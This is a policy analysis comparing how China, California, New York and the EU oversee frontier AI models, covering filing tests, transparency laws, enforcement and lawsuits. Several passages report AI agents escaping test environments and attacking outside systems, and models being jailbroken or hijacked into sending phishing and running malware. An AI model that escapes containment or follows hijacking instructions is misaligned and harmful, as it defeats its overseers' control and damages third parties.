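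The Chinese standard includes no tests that measure ability by giving the model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, ran this kind of test on DeepSeek's V4 model. CAISI set the model up as an agent, a system that can take many steps on its own, and gave it "capture the flag" exercises. In these exercises, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text.

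### Frameworks and standards on severe risks

Chinese authorities deal with severe risks in other documents. The main one is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in 2024 and updated to version 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework does not bind companies but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Version 2.0 introduced a way of grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on how intelligent an AI system is, where people use it and how widely. Grading would treat a powerful model differently from a weak one, whereas the filing standard sets the same pass marks for both. TC260 was also preparing a national standard for grading AI applications. In the same month it issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but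 these do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also describes early signs that AI is improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance in case people can no longer predict or control where the technology is going. A long appendix covers the risks of agents.

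The most concrete new rules also cover agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first of its kind.

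A mandatory standard would give the CAC a firmer legal basis for stopping an unsafe agent than the recommended standard gives it for stopping an unsafe chatbot. It might also make companies test their systems' actions as well as the text they produce. But a standard on agents would not necessarily cover a chatbot that explains how to make a virus more dangerous, and none of these documents adds a test for biological weapons to the filing.

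Official opinion on the urgency of these risks has varied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance against advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

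### Tests of models already available in China

Outside evaluators have tested some Chinese models for the abilities and weaknesses that the filing standard leaves out. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

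CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, since it did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A response to a malicious request is also not necessarily useful to a criminal, and Chinese chatbots have filters around the model that may stop some requests. Even so, the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation. The standard's plain questions would also miss this weakness, because a model can refuse 95 percent of direct requests and still comply when jailbroken.

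CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The two results suggest that DeepSeek worked harder on political content than on resistance to misuse. The Chinese review gives companies a reason to do that, but the evaluation does not show that the review was the cause.

Later results were more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models with public weights. But NIST reports that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software for cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

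The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. The think tank has ties to the state and no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, so its finding makes it harder to attribute CAISI's similar results to national rivalry. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, The Standard reports.

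Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, runs the broadest set of tests. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia built it partly because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and no independent party verifies them. The same complaint applies to the tests that Chinese companies run for a filing.

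Concordia's findings have become more worrying. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A tripled index does not mean an attack is three times as likely, and any change in the tests between versions could explain part of the rise. The platform also covers American models, so the rise does not reflect Chinese models alone. Concordia exists to draw attention to severe risks, but it works in China and has less reason than CAISI to favour American companies.

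These abilities will probably become more common among the models Chinese companies file. CAISI estimated in its V4 evaluation that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. If that gap holds, Chinese companies could have models of similar ability in 2027, and the current standard would test them with the same kinds of questions it uses for a weak chatbot.

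### Adding tests of dangerous abilities

The CAC could add tests of dangerous abilities to the review without building a new approval system, since officials already get access to a model before launch and can hold it back. The main objection is that they lack the expertise. A provincial office used to judging political content may have nobody who can tell a dangerous virology answer from a textbook one, and a badly designed test could reassure the public while delaying harmless products. This is a good reason to keep such tests out of the provincial offices, but a weaker reason to have no tests at all, because Concordia and the state-affiliated think tank already run relevant tests in China, and the CAC may already outsource some of its testing. The number of filings is a more practical difficulty. About two new filings were accepted each day in the autumn of 2026, too many for specialists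 to examine every chatbot in depth, so the CAC would need a threshold that singles out the most capable models. The filing standard has none, though the risk levels in TC260's framework could provide a starting point.

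## What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the dangers that China's filing standard leaves out, such as help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. But neither law specifies which tests a developer must run or what result a model must reach. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and avoid false statements about it. New York's amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works almost the same way as California's.

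### The frontier AI framework

A framework is a company's own rulebook for catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that it must cover. The company must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside evaluators and takes account of technical standards and industry best practices. Finally, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to serious incidents, handles the risks of internal use, manages the whole process, and updates the framework.

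The law lets each company decide the content of what it publishes. One developer might set its threshold at a model that helps a beginner make a known toxin, and another at a model that helps an expert design a new one, and both would comply.

The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January 2026, OpenAI, for example, has had to follow its framework, the Preparedness Framework, or risk a penalty.

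A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This wording appears to let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser one and explain the change up to a month later.

The company may also black out parts of what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full text for five years, but neither law gives officials an automatic right to read it, so they would have to ask for it or demand it in an investigation.

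The two states' frameworks differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide for the law firm's clients, treats them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, the March 2026 amendment, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Companies will probably write one document for both states, so New York's standard could determine how much detail they publish in California too.

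### The transparency report

The basic transparency report contains little about safety, and a smaller developer can complete it without mentioning any tests. Frontier developers of any size must give their website, a way for people to contact them, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card, which many developers already publish with a new model. Because the law requires only summaries, outside researchers may not learn enough to repeat the tests.

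A developer must publish a report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has some control over how often it reports.

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Deployment means giving an outside party access, so the duty applies even to a private contract with one customer, but not to use by the company's own engineers, even if that lasts for years.

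Neither state requires the developer to send officials a draft of the report or wait for comments, so a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time. If a virologist then reads the report and finds a serious gap in the safeguards, she can write to the company, the press or the attorney general, but customers are already using the model. In China, officials question a chatbot before the public has access to it.

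### Promises and false statements

The strongest duty in both laws is for a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises an outside test before every major release, skipping the test is a violation, even though the state does not otherwise require one.

The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. This exemption may protect a developer that honestly misjudges a model because its tests were poor, but it does not protect one that conceals a bad result.

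These duties give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model until its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous biology questions, the attorney general can check the number, but almost any safeguard might satisfy a promise of "safeguards appropriate to the risk". California sets no minimum level of precision. New York requires detail, which might rule out the vaguest promises, but only if officials enforce the requirement.

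### A dangerous model, accurately disclosed

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a frontier model. The company's framework classifies a model as high-risk if it can help someone with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus. Under the framework, a safety committee must review a high-risk model's safeguards and advise the chief executive, who then decides.

The company's tests show that the model gives this help and that testers get around the safeguards in 20 of 100 attempts. The committee advises against release. The chief executive reads the advice, considers what competitors are about to launch, and releases the model.

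| Duty | What the company does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Has one on its website that covers all ten subjects | Yes |
| Follow the framework | Runs the tests, holds the review and leaves the decision to the chief executive | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report by launch | Publishes it on launch day | Yes |
| Summarise the risk assessment and results | Reports the danger, the 20 failures and the committee's advice | Yes |
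| Avoid false statements | Claims no more safety than it found | Yes |

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act forbids this release. Both legislatures stated that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but neither made due care a duty with a penalty.

If the framework instead ruled out release until the safeguards failed in fewer than 1 of 100 attempts, the company would break the law by launching before then, and in California it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million. It might avoid the penalty by changing the rule before launch and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

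Other laws still apply. If a customer used the model to start an outbreak, victims could sue the company and use its own report to help prove that it knew of the danger. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene under general laws on business conduct. But in either case, a court would have to decide whether the release was wrongful, probably long after it happened.

### What New York removed and what it added

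The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have given New York a way to challenge this release. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

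This ban, like the similar one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would not have created a licence, because the company would still have judged the risk itself. But the attorney general could have gone to court on launch day with the company's own test results as evidence. The company might have replied that the risk was reasonable, a word the act did not define. A virologist could consider a 20 percent failure rate reckless, while a company could consider it acceptable if its competitors did no better.

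Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the act would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair complaint about the word "unreasonable", but the March amendment removed the ban instead of defining the word.

A better argument for removing it is that a company that may have to withdraw a model because of its own test results has a reason to test less, or to avoid writing the results down. A company has less to lose from honesty under a disclosure regime. The December text partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The amendment removed those requirements too, along with the attorney general's right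 to see the safety protocol on request with only the redactions federal law required.

The amendment also narrowed the range of models covered. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original act covered some models produced by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. A distilled model can keep many of the larger model's abilities while using a fraction of the computing power. Under the amendment, a distilled model needs a report only if its own training passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

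Cooley adds that the March amendment dropped an annual independent audit and a section protecting employees. Both appear in the bill as introduced, New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, but not in the text Hochul signed, so the legislature must have removed them before it passed the bill. An outside auditor would have read the unredacted documents, checked the company's compliance and internal controls, and signed a report, which the company would have had to publish with suitable redactions.

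In return, New York gained a regulator with more power than California's. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to seek a leading role, as it has in cybersecurity for almost a decade. Large developers will pay the office's costs, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed the required disclosure statement. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no general power to write rules. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to adopt them.

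The New York office probably could not bring back the ban on dangerous releases, because it is allowed to write rules to carry out the act, and the act no longer contains a ban. Requiring more detailed test results would be easier to defend in court.

### Penalties

Both states leave lawsuits over these duties to the attorney general.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
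| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No statement required | $1,000 a day |
| Protection for staff in the AI law | Yes | No |

Large frontier developers face penalties if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report a serious incident or do not follow their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but neither state's act sets a fine for failing to do so.

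For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for larger companies the share is even smaller. New York's bill as introduced would have set the maximum penalty at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation.

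The attorney general might be able to count several violations in one case, which would raise the total fine. Even so, a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit than about the fine.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees may know about hidden test results or broken promises that published reports don't reveal. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence her, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

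Covered employees have strong protection. If an employee sues over her dismissal, she must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses.

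In the example of the dangerous virus, SB 53 would protect a member of the safety committee who told the attorney general about the danger, even though the company had broken no rule in the law. It would not protect an engineer in another department who noticed the same danger. California's general whistleblower law could protect the engineer if he reported a violation, but the company has not violated SB 53.

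New York's act has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. The bill as introduced would have protected contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers as well as ordinary employees, and a company that punished one of them would have paid that person a penalty of up to $10,000. New York staff must now rely on whatever protection general employment law gives them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

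The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might facilitate significant harm. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards the framework required against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

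OpenAI denied this, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Outsiders therefore received the clarification only when OpenAI released the model.

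Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that the company could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of independent work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

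The dispute exposes a weakness in making a company's framework the legal standard. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests that showed it did not apply. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, and SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not a failure to follow its framework. But only the attorney general can seek the penalty. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

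The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI's framework and safety report were both published and could be compared. Publication also gave OpenAI more reason to explain itself. The complaint came too late to prevent the launch.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A much larger case followed in the autumn, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, alongside general monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law.

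Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims rest on general laws that cover far more than AI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, an activity that harms a community or a large number of people.

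The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law would matter far more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general recover money for a breach of the transparency duties.

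These general laws also let Bonta argue that the testing itself was unsafe. Under SB 53 he would need to show that OpenAI had departed from its framework, made a false statement or failed to report something. A breach of SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition claim, since that law covers unlawful practices.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out his company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published about the attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

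### Publicity, liability and a federal standard

Supporters of disclosure expect it to discipline developers even if the state cannot stop a release. Journalists and watchdogs can embarrass a company that breaks its promises, injured people can use its reports in court, and employees can reveal what the reports leave out. Disclosure also costs less than pre-launch approval, because developers do not lose months of sales while officials test a model and the state does not need staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

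The events of 2026 support part of this argument. The Midas Project found a possible breach within days, and Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's public promises about safety as evidence of deception. But both reactions came after the conduct they concerned. The attorney general's office also said it still did not know the full scope of the incidents because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is an accusation from one side of a lawsuit, but it suggests that in SB 53's first year, the documents the law requires did not give the state all the information it wanted.

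Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan he thought the law only required a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is inadequate as a federal standard. Newsom was more favourable in his signing message, quoted in Wilson Sonsini (2025). He asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any future national rules that maintain or exceed its protections, while keeping its "high bar".

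The critics' case is stronger against a federal version than against the state law. California can add stricter duties if SB 53 proves too weak, and other states can go further. A national law with the same content might block those stricter state rules, and the company in the virus example could then release its model anywhere in the country without breaking a rule on frontier AI.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the serious incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on warnings from protected employees. Both reports will give anonymous totals, so readers won't be able to tell which companies were involved. New York's first report is due a year later.

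## How the EU reviews a model without approving it

A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to do more than the laws of California and New York require. Before it releases a model, it must conclude that the model's risks are acceptable and send the European Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons and test results. But the company makes that judgment itself, and it can release the model on the day it sends the report, before anyone at the AI Office has read it.

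The EU's approach therefore falls between China's and that of the two American states. Its officials receive much more information than California's do and can require a company to withdraw a model, but they do not routinely test models before launch.

### The binding act and the voluntary code

The AI Act binds every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces on a website about the act run by that nonprofit group. The provider must:

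- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Article 55 doesn't set pass marks or specify particular tests. The details are in the 40-page safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Following the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with Article 55. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the act, but not for breaking the code alone. However, a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest defence.

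### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Many of them probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show some other way that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list either.

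Companies that refuse to sign the code still have all the duties in Article 55. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A company could, for example, submit its own safety framework and argue that it works as well as the code. This takes more work than signing, and the outcome is less certain. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission has announced it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and will give them "increased trust". A company that has not signed can therefore expect more questions, but it has not promised to follow the code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks.

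### Notifying the Commission

The process starts when a company trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The act presumes that such a model has systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is early because developers plan large training runs and allocate computing power in advance. The Commission can therefore hear about a model while the company is still training it.

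The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

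Notification is not an application. Article 52 does not tell the company to stop training, or to postpone the launch, until the Commission answers.

### The framework and the risks

A signatory next writes a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. In it, the company sets out the risk levels it recognises, the safeguards each level would require and who in the company is responsible. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. This estimate may be the most useful item for officials, because it lets them know about a dangerous model long before launch.

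The company must finish approving the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office, unlike officials in California, must have access to the full text within another five business days.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
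- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

California's definition of catastrophic risk has no counterpart to manipulation. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination and damage to democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it develops scenarios in which the harm could happen.

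### Testing inside and outside the company

The code requires tests for dangerous abilities, which the Chinese filing standard does not. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. If a company is worried about professional hackers, for example, it can't rely on a tester typing a few plain questions into a chatbot. Where appropriate, testers also get a version with most of the safeguards removed, since a criminal may find a way around them. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

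Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one. To use this exception, the signatory must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not add to the risk, and that no materially different danger is foreseeable.

The signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could become important, because few people can test for weapons risks and the companies all need them. Even with the exception, the EU goes further than California, which requires no outside tests.

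The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. It may give figures or use words such as "moderate".

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company compares its estimates with the levels in its framework. It must define these levels by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards.

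A signatory may release the model, use it or continue developing it only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or expects them to become so soon, it must take steps such as holding back or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. This is the code's closest equivalent to the ban on unreasonable risk that New York removed from the RAISE Act in March 2026.

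The safeguards, which the code calls mitigations, can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users at first. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable model.

In the earlier example of the dangerous virus, the chief executive could release the model under SB 53 because the company's framework left the decision to him. Under the code, the company would also have to find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and explain to the AI Office why it could tolerate safeguards that failed in 20 of 100 attempts. If it found the risk unacceptable and launched anyway, it would break its commitment. But the code sets no maximum failure rate that would prove the chief executive wrong if he insisted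 that the risk was acceptable.

### The Model Report

The company makes its case in the Model Report. It must give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include:

- all evaluation results that help to explain the risks;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
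- a description of the safeguards and their limits;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators;
- an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best results, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The company may redact only what national security laws require, whereas California also lets companies redact trade secrets.

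However, the public may learn less in the EU than in California. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project could not check a report that only the AI Office had seen.

A company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report "without delay". The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks, but the full test results can arrive up to three weeks after the public has started using the model.

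The table applies these deadlines to an imaginary first model from a company that uses all the time allowed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company commits enough computing power to exceed 10^25 operations |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 February | Last day to complete the framework |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the framework |
| 1 September | The company launches the model, and the Model Report is due |
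| 22 September | Last day for the full report if the company qualifies for the delay |

The code requires no further report on the new model between late February and the launch. The AI Office knows months ahead that the model is coming and how the company intends to judge it, but it may not see the test results until launch day or later.

After launch, the company must update the report if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. If the company's own changes to a model require an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing those changes. It must also report serious incidents.

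### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but they do not yet cover every model. According to the European Commission, the act will not apply until 2 August 2027 to models that companies placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so the delay matters mainly for older models that businesses have built into their products.

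In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that, under the draft, access could extend to source code, weights and the computers that host the model. With the weights, an evaluator could test the model without the provider's filters.

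Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can also require a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Only the first measure requires an evaluation. The others need only be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the Commission could have a model withdrawn without testing it first, though a company would probably challenge such a decision in court.

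Article 93 calls all these measures requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company before making a request. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or does not carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the virus example, with annual revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million, 60 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The company has a right to respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice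 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office may have sent them on more than one day.

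One set of questions, on safety, covered security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after launch. The other, on copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a lower figure of about 20 in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

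The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. By 9 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. The Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

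Mätzler notes that the AI Office called its letter a "simple request for information". The name may be misleading, because a company can leave a simple request unanswered under the act's rules for AI systems, but a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it does not answer. The AI Office also used the safety requests to send companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models, so it was already telling them what it expects.

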